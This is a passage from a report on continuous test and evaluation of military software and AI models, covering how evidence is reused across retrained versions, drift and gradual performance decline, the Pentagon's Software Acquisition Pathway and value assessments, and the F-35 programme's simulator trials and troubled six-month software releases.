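AI researchers now apply these ideas to deployed systems. *WATCH* (2025) describes how to monitor whether new data still follow the pattern of earlier data, which could warn a unit of drift before anyone has confirmed every truck's true location. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) deals with systems whose correct answers arrive late. It sets out the theory of continuous monitoring, but its experiment uses simple thresholds.

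Sieck and Kolsti count early stopping among the benefits of Bayesian methods, because a team can treat interim results as final once it has learned enough. Freeman and Kerr report work on how many miles of Stryker testing this could have saved. If the prior was right, the posterior probability remains valid however often analysts check it. But an official who accepts a system the first time the probability that it is good enough passes 90 per cent will still accept more bad systems by checking more often.

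Drug regulators have dealt with the same issue. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that Bayesian trials can control errors about as well as conventional ones if statisticians calibrate the stopping thresholds, usually by simulating the trial many times beforehand. Weapons testers would have to calibrate their thresholds too before claiming the savings.

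### When developers retrain the model

The Stryker analysts could reasonably assume that the vehicles in the two tests were much the same, because the Army made no major changes between late developmental testing and the operational test. Analysts cannot assume the same of a model that has been retrained between tests. *A Framework for Using Priors in a Continuum of Testing* (Sieck and Krometis, 2024) discusses how priors should change when engineers modify a system between phases, but its worked example is also the Stryker.

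*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that after a material change to a system, evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring rules and evidence about the unchanged parts, but they need new evidence for claims about the model's outputs. If versions change too quickly to collect that evidence, the paper argues that the old results do not apply by default and the intended use may be impractical.

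*Don't Pass@k* (2025) used an original model's results as the prior for its updated version. With a few new trials, these priors ranked several updated models more accurately than a flat prior did. This is encouraging, but both versions of each model answered the same questions, and a model can keep its rank while falling below a safety requirement.

*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) gives earlier data much less weight than the truck example did. It uses millions of public results to set the mean of the prior for a system on a new benchmark, but the prior counts as only two trials, compared with 25 for the developmental test at half weight. If *m* is the prior mean, the estimate after *s* successes in *n* trials is (2*m* + *s*)/(2 + *n*), so even a small new test can outweigh the public results.

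Discounting earlier evidence at a fixed rate limits how precise the estimate can become. Suppose testers run 30 new trials on every monthly version and halve the weight of all earlier evidence each time. The evidence never adds up to more than 60 trials, because 30 + 15 + 7.5 and so on approaches 60. However many years the programme runs, the estimate will be no more precise than one from a single test of 60 trials.

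The old evidence can also hide a sudden fault. If earlier versions found 90 per cent of trucks, the halved evidence amounts to 27 finds and 3 misses. Suppose a faulty new version then finds only 21 of 30 trucks, or 70 per cent. With the flat prior included, the combined estimate is 49/62, or 79 per cent. Box's check would only just flag the conflict, at 4.6 per cent against a threshold of 5 per cent. Evaluators should therefore report the new version's own result next to the combined one.

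Slow decline is harder to catch. A regulator approves each update because it seems hardly worse than the last, and the small losses accumulate. Medical researchers call this "bio-creep". If a detector is allowed to lose one percentage point a month, it could fall from 90 to 78 per cent in a year. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports simulations in which bio-creep happened regularly under approval policies without guaranteed error rates. Two policies that limited the total risk across all updates controlled it and still approved most useful changes.

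Those two policies assumed that the patients and the source of the data stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that such guarantees can fail when conditions change over time, and looks for methods that can handle those changes. A military opponent changes conditions on purpose, so a fielded weapon's situation is closer to the one in this paper.

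Testers can run both versions on the same recordings to help them choose the weight, provided that the developers haven't trained on those recordings. In the first section's example, the January and February models had almost the same score, but most of the trucks that only the February model missed were under camouflage nets. It would make more sense to use a high weight for trucks in the open and a weight near 0 for trucks under nets than to use a single weight near 1 for both.

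Even this comparison covers only the conditions in the recordings. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) proves a version of this point for AI systems that analyse medical trials. If an updated system uses a kind of information that no validation scenario varies, its error rate may depend on something untested. The remedy is to add scenarios whenever the system gains a capability. For example, if a retrained truck detector began to rely on shadows, recordings made only at noon would no longer be enough.

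When an unchanged model moves from desert to forest, evaluators also have to decide how much weight to give the desert results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative methods for applying earlier evidence to a new environment or a replacement system when there is reason to think that failures will be no more likely than before. The drone unit has no such reason, so its evaluators should give the desert results a weight at or near zero.

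If the detector is good, starting again need not take many trials. From a flat prior, 28 finds in a row in the forest would make it more than 95 per cent probable that the detector meets the 90 per cent requirement. With one miss, reaching that probability would take 44 finds in 45 trials.

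## The Software Acquisition Pathway: continuous testing and yearly value assessments

Evaluators can keep up with monthly releases only if someone is required to collect results on each one. The Pentagon has had rules to that effect for custom-built software since 2020. Programmes on its Software Acquisition Pathway must build testing into development, deliver new capabilities at least once a year, and ask users every year whether the results were worth the money.

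### Origin and required pace

The pathway grew out of *Software Is Never Done*, a 2019 study by the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. Pilot programmes then shaped the rules, according to O'Hearn, Smith and Creel's *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* (2026). All three work at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that helps programmes adopt the pathway.

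Congress ordered the Pentagon to create the pathway in section 800 of the defence act for fiscal 2020. *DOD Mandates Use of Software Acquisition Pathway for Software Development Procurements*, a legal alert, notes that programmes on the pathway do not count as major defence programmes and skip the Pentagon's usual process for approving requirements. The law that bars full production before an operational test was written for major weapons, so it does not automatically cover this software.

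The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), a binding instruction, divides the work into planning and execution. During planning, a sponsor who represents the future users oversees the writing of a short statement of their needs. The programme manager prepares an acquisition strategy, a test strategy and a cost estimate. The manager and sponsor sign a user agreement, which commits users' time and settles who decides whether a release is ready for operations. Before execution starts, a decision authority, normally the service's head of acquisition or a delegate, checks these documents.

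During execution, developers first build a minimum viable product, an early version with just enough functions for users to try and criticise. If that version is good enough for operations, the programme fields it. Otherwise, developers extend it until it is. The programme must get an application into an operational environment, with appropriate operational testing, within a year of first committing money to develop it, and must release further versions at least yearly. By comparison, GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, though most of them have to build a whole weapon.

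Software embedded in a weapon has a looser delivery deadline. Until the military accepts the weapon for operations, yearly deliveries can go to a realistic test environment instead of to troops. A programme could therefore deliver missile software on time for years before any unit used it in service. Once the weapon is accepted, software updates follow the weapon's own schedule.

### One release, from plan to field

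In this invented example, the reconnaissance drone's ground station has an application that sends the positions of marked trucks to an artillery unit. A new release will let the operator send several marks at once. The main steps come from *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), a manual by the Department of Defense's operational testing office.

The team first defines "done", the conditions the release must meet. It also considers how an enemy might attack the application and which failures would most harm the mission. Operational testers take part so that the definition covers combat use as well as technical functions.

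As developers write code, they run unit tests on small pieces of it, such as the code that converts a point in the video to map coordinates. Regression tests then repeat 2,000 earlier checks to make sure the new code hasn't broken old functions. Other tools look for security faults. One lists the open-source components and finds that one has a known vulnerability, so the team replaces that component. Another searches the source code for errors without running it.

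Developers and government testers next run the complete application, try to break into it, and check its connection to the artillery unit's software. They move the application to a copy of the operational network, where it passes every automated check.

Eight soldiers then use it on a simulated mission. Three of them send the artillery unit the mark for a truck that they meant to leave out, because the screen doesn't show clearly which marks are selected. The automated tests missed this problem because the software did what its specification required. The developers change the screen, and the soldiers repeat the mission without the error.

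"Control gates" separate these phases. At the early gates, the development team decides whether the release may go forward. The product owner, who sets the team's priorities, decides whether to release, deliver and deploy the software. The programme's test plan must state the criteria for each decision and who makes it.

The product owner fields the release to one battalion before the rest of the army. The application automatically reports crashes and delays, and a help desk records complaints. The pathway instruction requires this kind of continuous monitoring, partly to support "continuous operational test". When crews report that the application freezes if the radio link drops, the developers fix the fault. They also add a regression test that cuts the link, and every later release has to pass it.

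Military software also needs a security official's permission to run on a network. The instruction encourages continuous authority to operate, under which the official relies on constant monitoring and automated security tests instead of approving each release from scratch.

### What a value assessment asks

At least once a year after fielding, the sponsor and users must judge whether the software has improved their work enough, and soon enough, to justify its cost. The Defense Acquisition University's *Value Assessment* gives official guidance on this assessment. The programme office usually starts the process and collects users' views, although the sponsor can take charge.

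Assessors can consider mission results, costs, workload, the number of operators needed, trouble reports, how many units use the software, and how satisfied those units are. They choose one of five ratings. The guidance suggests "exceptional" if the software exceeded expectations in every area measured, "high" if it did so in at least one, "moderate" if it met most expectations, "low" if it met some, and "no value" if it met none.

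| What assessors measured | Goal | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification range | 70 km | 80 km | High, for all three measures together |
| Identification accuracy | 70% | 80% | (as above) |
| Operating time | 150 hours | 150 hours | (as above) |
| New users per month | 100 | 500 | Exceptional |
| User satisfaction | None stated; 63% in the last cycle | 72% | Exceptional |
| Releases per year | 6 | 4 | Moderate, for both measures together |
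| Share of changes that fail | Under 6% | 10% | (as above) |

In the last example, the programme missed both goals, which would mean "no value" on the suggested scale, but it still gets "moderate" because the releases contained important functions and the failure rate was considered reasonable. Programmes can define the ratings more strictly, but the examples show how much discretion assessors have. On the suggested scale, software could earn a "high" rating by exceeding one expectation while falling short on all the others.

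Surveys add sampling error. The guidance recommends asking users how likely they are to recommend the software, then subtracting the share of unhappy users from the share of enthusiastic ones. In one example, 35 of 50 users are enthusiastic and 15 are unhappy, for a score of 40 per cent. If those 50 were a random sample of a much larger group, the score for the whole group could range from about 12 to 62 per cent. If they volunteered to answer, the estimate could be further off.

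The decision authority, sponsor and programme manager use the yearly value assessment to review progress, change plans and allocate resources, but the instruction sets no rating at which they must stop funding, withdraw the software or order an operational test. The assessment still gives them a set time to review software already in service. Most weapons have no such scheduled review after full production begins.

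A user's judgement of value also differs from an independent finding of effectiveness. The sponsor and users assess whether the software is worth its cost to them, while operational testers assess whether a unit equipped with it can carry out its missions. Guertin and Goodman (2023), in *Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) for Rapid Software Development*, cite tests in which the two assessments could have differed. A new threat detector helped helicopter crews succeed in their missions but sometimes gave them more work than flying without it, so crews might have undervalued it. Soldiers found an Army intelligence system easy to use, but their unit lacked developed procedures for using it in its mission, a problem that a satisfaction survey alone would have missed.

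Misses that crews don't see distorted the drone unit's log, and they can distort users' ratings too. Suppose an update to the drone's image-recognition model cuts its detection rate from 90 to 70 per cent but also halves its false alarms. Crews would notice the drop in false alarms but not most of the missed trucks, and might rate the update higher than the old version. Under the instruction, test results should inform the assessment, which would correct this error if someone had recently measured the detection rate.

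### Operational testers in a stream of releases

The operational testing office approves the test strategy and judges the results for pathway programmes under its oversight. The software testing manual calls for operational evaluation to support delivery of each new increment of capability. In 2023, Guertin, then head of the office, and Goodman, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, wrote that independent operational testing of every update was "neither feasible nor desirable".

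These positions are compatible because the manual lets testers match the amount of testing to the risk. A spelling correction in a menu might need only automated tests, while a new way of selecting targets would need testing with soldiers in a realistic exercise. Guertin and Goodman would base the risk assessment on automated tests, operational tests of earlier versions, and monitoring of fielded systems. They also suggest fielding a release to a few users first and collecting operational test data from them before a wider release.

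Guertin and Goodman consider automated tests essential, because people can no longer check every function of complex software by hand. But effectiveness depends on whether typical users can complete a whole mission. Testers of the military's electronic health record, for example, found that daily tasks took longer because hospitals' own procedures conflicted with those built into the software. Guertin and Goodman also want testers to check whether a programme can keep training and manuals up to date as the software changes. That would extend the usual idea of suitability, since a crew's training can become outdated even when the software is reliable.

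Judging each update separately can understate the total risk. Suppose each monthly update has a 3 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that automated tests miss. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one such fault in a year is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31 per cent, even though testers might reasonably call each update low-risk. An occasional operational test of the accumulated changes would guard against this cumulative risk, even if no single update justified one.

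### Adoption and the rules since 2025

On 6 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for all software development in business and weapon programmes. The Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025) also made two flexible contracting methods the default for programmes on the pathway, to bring in more commercial companies, but contains no new testing rules. According to Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, business systems already in execution should switch at the next logical point, such as a major update.

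Officials and executives were both optimistic and anxious about the order, Albon reported two weeks later in *In the wake of Hegseth's software memo, experts eye further change*. They also called for broader changes to how the Pentagon tests and funds software.

Programmes have found the pathway hard to follow. O'Hearn and colleagues describe five common problems but do not count how many programmes have them. Some teams copy detailed requirements from the old process into what should be a short, flexible statement of need. Some choose measurements that reveal delays too late to correct them. User agreements often involve people too far removed from daily use of the software, or overlook some types of user. These flaws in user agreements also weaken value assessments, which rely on the same relationships with users.

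*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) cites an earlier GAO audit that found that programmes adopted modern software practices inconsistently. GAO's December 2025 review rated the pathway's testing policy above those for major weapons, but that rating doesn't show whether programmes follow the policy. The value assessment guidance quotes one pilot programme that reported cutting the average time to deliver value and get feedback from three years to 10 months. This self-reported figure measures speed, not whether the software worked in the field.

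Congress also requires yearly reports on software delivery speed until the end of 2028, under a 2022 provision reproduced in Defense Acquisition University's *Software in NDAAs*. The Pentagon must group software by how often it delivers new capabilities, from under three months to nearly 12, and explain any case that takes longer. Programmes also send data to the Pentagon's acquisition office twice a year. Under the pathway instruction, the office uses these data to improve the pathway, not to oversee individual programmes. This may encourage managers to report problems honestly, but it also means the reports give nobody a reason to step in when a programme is failing.

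The Pentagon has kept the 2020 instruction and added further rules. DAU's list of policy changes included no revision of the instruction as of mid-2026. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, keeps the pathway as the preferred route and leaves value assessments under the 2020 rules. The new instruction covers nearly all software beyond the research and prototype stages, including software embedded in weapons.

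The new instruction also requires "a seamless continuum" of developmental and operational testing. This makes Collins and Senechal's central idea binding policy, at least for software. Testers can share data from the same events but must evaluate the data separately for developmental and operational purposes.

Operational testers must also accept validated automated results and records from operations as "test evidence of sufficient operational fidelity". This could mean that testers must first establish that the evidence is realistic enough, or that they must treat it as realistic enough once someone has validated it. On the second reading, a programme could use such evidence in place of more of its trials with soldiers.

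### What a rollback cannot undo

Frequent releases are less risky when developers can easily reverse a bad one. The September 2026 instruction requires software to be able to recover or return to an earlier version. A web application's developers can often restore the old version in minutes, but only after they have noticed the fault and traced it to the update.

Suppose a faulty update makes the drone's application send a wrong position on one mission in 200. If the army installs it on ten drones that each fly two missions a day, the first error will appear after about ten days on average. If engineers then need three days to find the cause, an average of 0.3 more errors will occur before the rollback. If the army updates 200 drones at once, the first error will appear after about half a day on average, but about six more will occur during the three-day investigation. Fielding to a small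 group first therefore limits the harm, but it can't reverse a strike on the wrong position, and for some weapons even one such error would be unacceptable.

Hardware makes reversing an update slower still. The old version may not work with a newly fitted radar, or with other systems whose software has changed to match the update. Some units also have no connection for receiving the old version. The pathway instruction requires programmes with embedded software to assess safety-critical risks and to align their software tests with the weapon's tests. These precautions are sensible, but they tie the software to the weapon's slower schedule.

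Rolling back a retrained AI model restores its old numerical weights exactly. That would have been a good remedy for the drone's February version, which began to miss trucks under camouflage nets. It would not help the unit that moved from desert to forest, because the earlier versions were also trained on desert pictures. In that case, the model has to change or commanders have to stop relying on it. O'Hearn and colleagues write that detecting drift requires a monitoring system and human oversight, and that programmes may struggle to find the staff and resources to retrain a model promptly, especially with classified data.

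Lugo and Davis tested whether the pathway's rules would guide a programme through such problems. They followed an invented AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning documents and decisions, and rated the guidance at each point as explicit, partial or absent. The rules covered modular development and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no guidance on managing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it and dealing with drift. Supplementary documents filled some gaps, but programme offices had to find and interpret them on their own. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the existing pathway instead of creating a separate one.

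Their collection of policies dates from November 2025, and the Department of War's September 2026 instruction has since filled part of the gap. It requires officials to set measurable performance benchmarks for each AI capability, confirm before deployment that the system meets them, and continuously monitor its performance against them during operations. The drone unit would still need ground truth to measure its detection rate in the forest. The instruction doesn't specify how far performance may fall before someone must retrain, restrict or withdraw the model.

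## The F-35: simulator evidence and the charge that troops do the testing

The F-35 fighter programme, the largest US weapons programme, adopted frequent software releases about two years before the Pentagon created its software pathway. It also used a simulator for a large part of its initial operational test. Its experience can therefore be used to examine two hopes behind continuous evaluation: that models can provide evidence that live tests can't, and that troops gain more from frequent releases than from waiting for a finished product.

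Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 in three variants. The F-35A uses ordinary runways, the F-35B can land vertically, and the F-35C flies from aircraft carriers. Most of the public evidence on their testing comes from the operational testing office (DOT&E), which has reported on the programme every year. Those reports disappeared from its website in 2026, but POGO keeps copies.

### Why live flights were not enough

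In a war with a major power, F-35 pilots would face many modern fighters, radars and missile batteries at once. No US test range can reproduce that. Smith (2018) said in *Joint Simulation Environment*, a briefing for the Navy's aviation command, that testers could not carry out a significant percentage of the planned operational tests on open-air ranges.

The live part of the test still included 89 mission trials, in which US pilots played the enemy and ground equipment imitated enemy radars. Nobody could fire a missile at an aircraft with a pilot in it, so range computers simulated those shots, calculated which would have hit, and showed the controllers which aircraft to remove from the fight. In 75 separate events, F-35 pilots used real weapons against drones and ground targets.

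These trials fell well short of the plan, as DOT&E's (2024) report on the test, public only in redacted form, explained. The hardest defensive scenario called for four opponents as modern as the F-35, but only one trial included any such aircraft. When too few opponents were available, controllers sent "destroyed" aircraft back into the fight. In 13 of the 20 trials that combined attacks on air defences and other ground targets, maintenance problems kept testers from flying the planned groups of four F-35s of the same variant.

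The live trials also relied on a computer model that nobody could check. No real missiles were fired at the F-35s, so the model generated the missile warnings that pilots saw. It assumed perfect tracking and could show a radar track even when the radar was on standby. DOT&E thought these warnings were very probably much better than the real sensors would provide, which sometimes favoured the F-35. The office couldn't say by how much, because safety rules forbid the live-missile tests needed to find out.

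The alternative was the Joint Simulation Environment at the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland. Pilots sit in cockpits with the F-35's full controls and displays, inside domes that show the outside world. A Lockheed Martin model called "F-35 In-A-Box" simulates the aircraft and its sensors. Other pilots fly the enemy fighters from similar domes, and computers generate the missile batteries, radars and terrain. In fiscal 2020 DOT&E called the simulator the only place to evaluate the F-35 adequately, apart from actual combat against a near-equal enemy.

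### Eight years of building and checking

The programme had planned since 2007 to use laboratories and models as test venues, according to an early DOT&E report. Lockheed Martin managed the first version of the simulator. In 2015 the programme office moved the work to a government team, which expected to finish in 2017. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2021 describes how the completion date then slipped by nearly a year for every year that passed. The team had underestimated how hard it would be to join the aircraft model to all the others and show that the combined simulation was accurate. In May 2021 reviewers from three research institutions concluded that the project needed more money and staff.

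Much of this effort went into model validation. Engineers first compared each component, such as the simulated radar, with measurements from flight tests. They then checked whether the components interacted correctly. Accreditation is the formal approval to use a model for a stated purpose. In October 2022 the officials responsible for it expected to approve 74 per cent of the component packages, according to the fiscal 2022 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. Work on the interactions was still under way.

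In an invented example of such a comparison, a radar detects a certain type of aircraft at an average distance of 80 kilometres over 12 test flights, with a standard deviation of 6 kilometres. The uncertainty in that average is 6/√12, or about 1.7 kilometres. If the model predicts 84 kilometres, it is off by about 2.3 times the uncertainty, so it is probably too optimistic and engineers should correct it. They would need to repeat the comparison for other targets, altitudes and kinds of jamming. The radar model and the jammer model might each match the flight data and still give wrong results together, for instance if the simulator passed the jamming signal to only one of four F-35s. Engineers could catch such errors by recreating a whole live trial in the simulator and comparing the outcomes.

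Such comparisons require ground truth. In the live trials against ships, the Navy did not provide the target ships' positions or say which of their radars were on, so analysts couldn't precisely compare what the F-35s had detected with what was there.

The simulator is most useful for battles that no test range can stage, so there is no flight data to validate it against in those cases. Confidence in a simulated battle with dozens of modern threats has to rest on the accuracy of the simulator's parts, on smaller live fights that it reproduced well, and on engineers' judgement about the rest. DOT&E warned that the simulator had been validated only for a "relatively narrow range of threats and operational conditions". Its results could not be reliably extended to more advanced enemies or harder conditions.

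Live testing remained necessary even with the simulator. The office wrote that the simulated trials could not have been credible without data from the open-air trials and developmental testing. The models weren't detailed enough to predict how an actual radar or electronic warfare system would perform once installed in an aircraft.

### The simulator trials of September 2023

The F-35 executive committee accredited the simulator, with limitations, on 1 September 2023. The simulator still had 65 known deficiencies, but DOT&E judged that testers could work around them. A week later, after eight years of preparation, DOT&E approved the scored trials. The team finished them on 21 September, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

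Testers ran 64 mission trials in the simulator, or 42 per cent of all the mission trials in the initial operational test. The fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* lists 31 attack missions, 22 defences against cruise missiles and 11 defences against aircraft. The simulator could supply the modern enemy fighters that the ranges lacked. It could also simulate up to 22 cruise missiles in one trial, some of them supersonic.

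DOT&E considered the simulator's mission results more credible than those from the open-air trials, mainly because the simulated threats were more realistic. The results are redacted, but even if the simulator was accurate and the F-35s succeeded in all 31 attack missions, their true failure rate could still have been as high as 9 per cent. If they succeeded in all 11 defences against aircraft, the true failure rate for those missions could have been as high as 24 per cent.

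The office also listed gaps in the simulator trials. A third of the trials were cruise missile scenarios, which were too limited for testers to assess that mission from start to finish. The simulated F-35s also never broke down, whereas breakdowns had repeatedly disrupted plans in the live trials. To estimate how many F-35s would reach a battle, commanders have to combine the simulator's results with maintenance records.

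The simulated aircraft also ran outdated software, the version pilots had used when formal open-air testing began in December 2018, although squadrons had since received several newer releases. DOT&E accepted this because those releases had added very little capability. If the programme had delivered substantial new functions every six months, as planned, the simulator would have been about nine releases behind by September 2023, and its results would have been much weaker evidence about the aircraft in service.

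Each substantial release therefore requires new validation. The programme began integrating a newer aircraft model in August 2024, and in its fiscal 2025 report, *F-35 Lightning II*, DOT&E expected accreditation in fiscal 2027. The model represents software that first flew in December 2021. DOT&E wants an updated model for every release, but the programme planned to pay for only two more after this one. Licensing problems with the Lockheed Martin model had already caused delays. Collins and Senechal's digital engineering proposal would need a permanent budget and staff for this work, and contracts that give testers each new model on time.

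### Hundreds of aircraft before the test report

The US military received its first production F-35 in May 2011, while engineers were still developing many of the aircraft's combat functions. This overlap of production with development is called concurrency. It lets the services begin training pilots and mechanics years earlier, but they must refit early aircraft whenever engineers change the design.

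When the initial operational test ended in September 2023, the factory had built 628 F-35s for the US services and more than 900 in all. Legally, all of them were still part of limited, low-rate production, which had lasted nearly 13 years. Each year of delay to the simulator increased the number of aircraft built before the test was complete.

The office delivered its classified report in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March. POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* argues that Congress had no real chance to object. Staff for some members of the armed services committees still hadn't seen any version of the report in October 2024. POGO cites findings in the redacted copy that the F-35's gun could not hit its targets because of design and installation problems, and that every F-35A sortie in the test involved an aircraft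 whose stealth features were out of compliance. POGO wants a mandatory waiting period between such reports and production decisions.

A waiting period would give Congress time to read the report, but by 2024 it was too late for the report to inform the decision to buy the first 600 aircraft. The legal requirement to test before full-rate production had little effect once low-rate production had grown so large.

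### A software release every six months

In 2018, as the main development phase ended, the programme adopted a process called Continuous Capability Development and Delivery. Every six months, a release would fix known faults and add new functions. The table, based on DOT&E's reports for fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2025, compares the plan for five releases with what happened.

| Release | Test versions planned | Test versions needed | Time from first test flight to fielding |
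|---|---|---|---|
| 30R04 | 4 | 12 | About 13 months |
| 30R05 | 4 | At least 7 | Cancelled |
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 13 months |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | 13 months |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | More than 45 months; not fielded by September 2025 |

The F-35 programme sent a version of software release 30R04 to the field after six months and four test versions, and combat units found multiple problems in it. Engineers prepared a replacement that fixed 19 deficiencies and 37 other software anomalies. The services had planned to field the replacement in March 2020, but further faults delayed it until July. Operational testers kept testing it after its release and found eight more deficiencies, two of them in the most serious category.

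The schedule left little time to test the finished product. Developmental and operational testers flew the software during the same period and had seven days afterwards to recommend whether to produce it. The programme then combined the flight software with maintenance software, technical manuals and files describing enemy radars, parts of which were still being developed during the flight tests. According to DOT&E, the final package received "minimal, if any, testing prior to fielding".

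The plan for release 30R07 included 14 live tests of a new small bomb from the F-35B. Testers completed one in September 2022 and deferred the rest to later releases, while the Marine Corps put the production version of the software into service.

The programme had expected Lockheed Martin's laboratories and simulations to reduce the number of test flights, but they could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or large numbers of targets. It had also spent too little on regression testing. In fiscal 2025 operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. New versions also tended to set off false alarms in the system mechanics use to identify what needs repair, and the filters meant to remove those alarms lagged behind the software updates.

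DOT&E concluded that trying to deliver every six months made new functions arrive later than under the original schedule. The programme moved to a yearly cycle with 30R08, but that version took far longer than a year.

This is only weak evidence against frequent releases in general. DOT&E wrote that the programme had modelled its process on commercial "agile" software development but didn't follow the published practices, such as defining clearly what each release must do and testing it thoroughly. The programme scheduled releases faster than its laboratories, aircraft and staff could test them. Other programmes could make the same mistake, since it is easy to announce a shorter schedule.

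### New computers without the combat software

The programme's next upgrade, Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), replaced the aircraft's main computers, memory and cockpit displays. It was due in April 2023, according to Defense One (2025), but test flights began only that January, and by the end of September test pilots had completed 32 of the 205 flights planned. The existing software did not run properly on the new computers. Lockheed Martin kept building aircraft but parked them, because the services refused delivery for a year. The fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that the services agreed in July 2024 to accept the aircraft for training, after engineers had made the software more stable by switching off some combat functions that older F-35s already had.

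By the end of September 2025 the programme had delivered 158 aircraft with TR-3, and none of those sent to the US services was fit for combat. The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026) suggests that the aim may have been to let people start training before engineers had solved the remaining problems and restored the missing functions. But operational testing has to wait for the third TR-3 software release, because the programme considered the first two unsuitable for it.

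The upgrade also slowed work on older F-35s. Most of the developmental test aircraft had already received the new computers, so operational testers had to help find faults in 30R08, the software for the older jets. They stopped testing 30R08 in February 2024 because it was unstable and had two critical deficiencies. DOT&E concluded that the programme could not fix the old software and develop the new at the same time. The programme office and Lockheed Martin told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they were making progress (*New Pentagon Report*). Operational testers found later versions of 30R08 more stable and began dedicated trials in September 2025, but no new combat capability reached the fleet that fiscal year.

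More recent figures are hard to get. The Pentagon blocked publication of GAO's June 2026 report on F-35 production and modernisation, according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report*.

### The case against testing on the troops

Critics fear that continuous evaluation would make this pattern seem acceptable. If evaluation never ends, a programme can always postpone a difficult test until after fielding and describe the faults that troops then find as useful feedback.

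The moral objection begins with consent. A patient in a drug trial learns the known risks and can refuse to take part or leave later, whereas a pilot flies the aircraft and software that the squadron receives. By volunteering, pilots accepted the risk from the enemy and the risks that their own side couldn't reasonably remove, but not the risk of a fault that a few more test flights would have exposed. They may not know which functions are untested, since the most important findings are often classified.

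Soldiers and civilians on the ground have even less choice. In close air support, when an F-35 bombs enemy troops near friendly ones, an error in the target's position can kill people who have never heard of the software release. The F-35's tests were weak for this mission. The live trials had no changing ground battle, no troops making demands and no time pressure, and the simulator trials left the mission out. DOT&E wrote that testers therefore could not fully assess the aircraft in realistic close air support.

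The objection about money concerns leverage over the contractor. For a year the services refused TR-3 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin had to park them. When the services began accepting the aircraft without all their combat functions, they gave up their strongest leverage. Payments tied to later performance are a weaker substitute. Between 2020 and 2023 Lockheed Martin earned more than $114 million of about $269 million in incentive fees for keeping F-35s ready to fly, even though readiness mostly stagnated or fell, according to GAO findings reported by TechRadar. Withholding the rest did not reverse the trend. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time when an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 44 per cent in fiscal 2025.

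Early delivery also means more aircraft to refit. If a factory delivers ten aircraft a month and engineers take 18 months to find and correct a hardware fault, they then have 180 aircraft to repair, and each one leaves its squadron during the work. The F-35 programme had this problem even with its test fleet. The 23 aircraft in the operational test came from production lots 3 to 9, and mechanics had to bring the older ones up to the lot 9 standard before formal testing could start.

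### The replies

Defenders of early fielding answer that delay can kill people too, because troops who wait for a new system must keep using the old one, which may be more dangerous. One of the first functions added by the F-35's frequent releases automatically steers the aircraft away from the ground if it is about to crash. The F-35A and F-35B received it, but testing on the F-35C wasn't finished when the programme moved on to the next release, so at that point F-35C pilots had to fly without it.

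How much risk is worth taking depends on the alternative. In an invented example, an air force at war flies 10,000 missions in three months and loses one aircraft in every 1,000 missions, or ten in all. A new software release would cut the losses to five if it works, but raise them to 50 if it has a serious hidden fault. A three-month test would reveal the fault, but pilots would have to use the old software in the meantime. If *p* is the probability of such a fault, releasing the software at once gives lower expected losses when

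5(1 − *p*) + 50*p* < 10,

which means that *p* must be below one in nine, or about 11 per cent.

Good monitoring makes a larger risk acceptable. If the air force discovers the fault after one month and goes back to the old software, a faulty release leads to the loss of about 23 aircraft instead of 50. Immediate release is then the better choice as long as *p* is below about 27 per cent. In peacetime there are no combat losses to prevent, so waiting usually does much less harm, although a system that prevents crashes saves lives at any time.

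Supporters of early fielding therefore need to show that the new system is better than the old one and that serious faults are unlikely. The F-35 programme has produced little evidence on either point. Testers had planned 18 trials to compare the F-35 with F-16 and F/A-18 fighters. DOT&E agreed to cut these to two because of their cost and their effect on schedules and operations, and the two did not produce enough data for a comparison. 30R04 still had two faults of the most serious kind after 12 test versions. Not every such fault would lead to the loss of an aircraft, but given that record, supporters can't simply assume that *p* is small.

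Another reply is that no test can cover every condition. The operational testing office, DOT&E, accepts this, and wrote in fiscal 2024 that the complexity of software and AI models "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone". The simulator's narrow range of validated threats supports the same conclusion. This is a reason to continue testing after fielding, but it doesn't excuse a programme from running the tests it can run beforehand. Many of the faults in 30R08 were in functions that testers already knew how to check.

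Staged release can also limit the harm. Pilots who use TR-3 aircraft only for training don't depend on the missing functions in battle, so the restriction protects them from some of the danger critics describe. It does much less to limit costs and retrofits, because the services have accepted 158 aircraft at an early stage of testing. A small first group would have taught engineers much of what they needed to know and left fewer aircraft to modify. A stage should also have a clear end, but in fiscal 2024 DOT&E wrote that it did not know the full limits of these aircraft in combat or when the programme would restore their missing functions.

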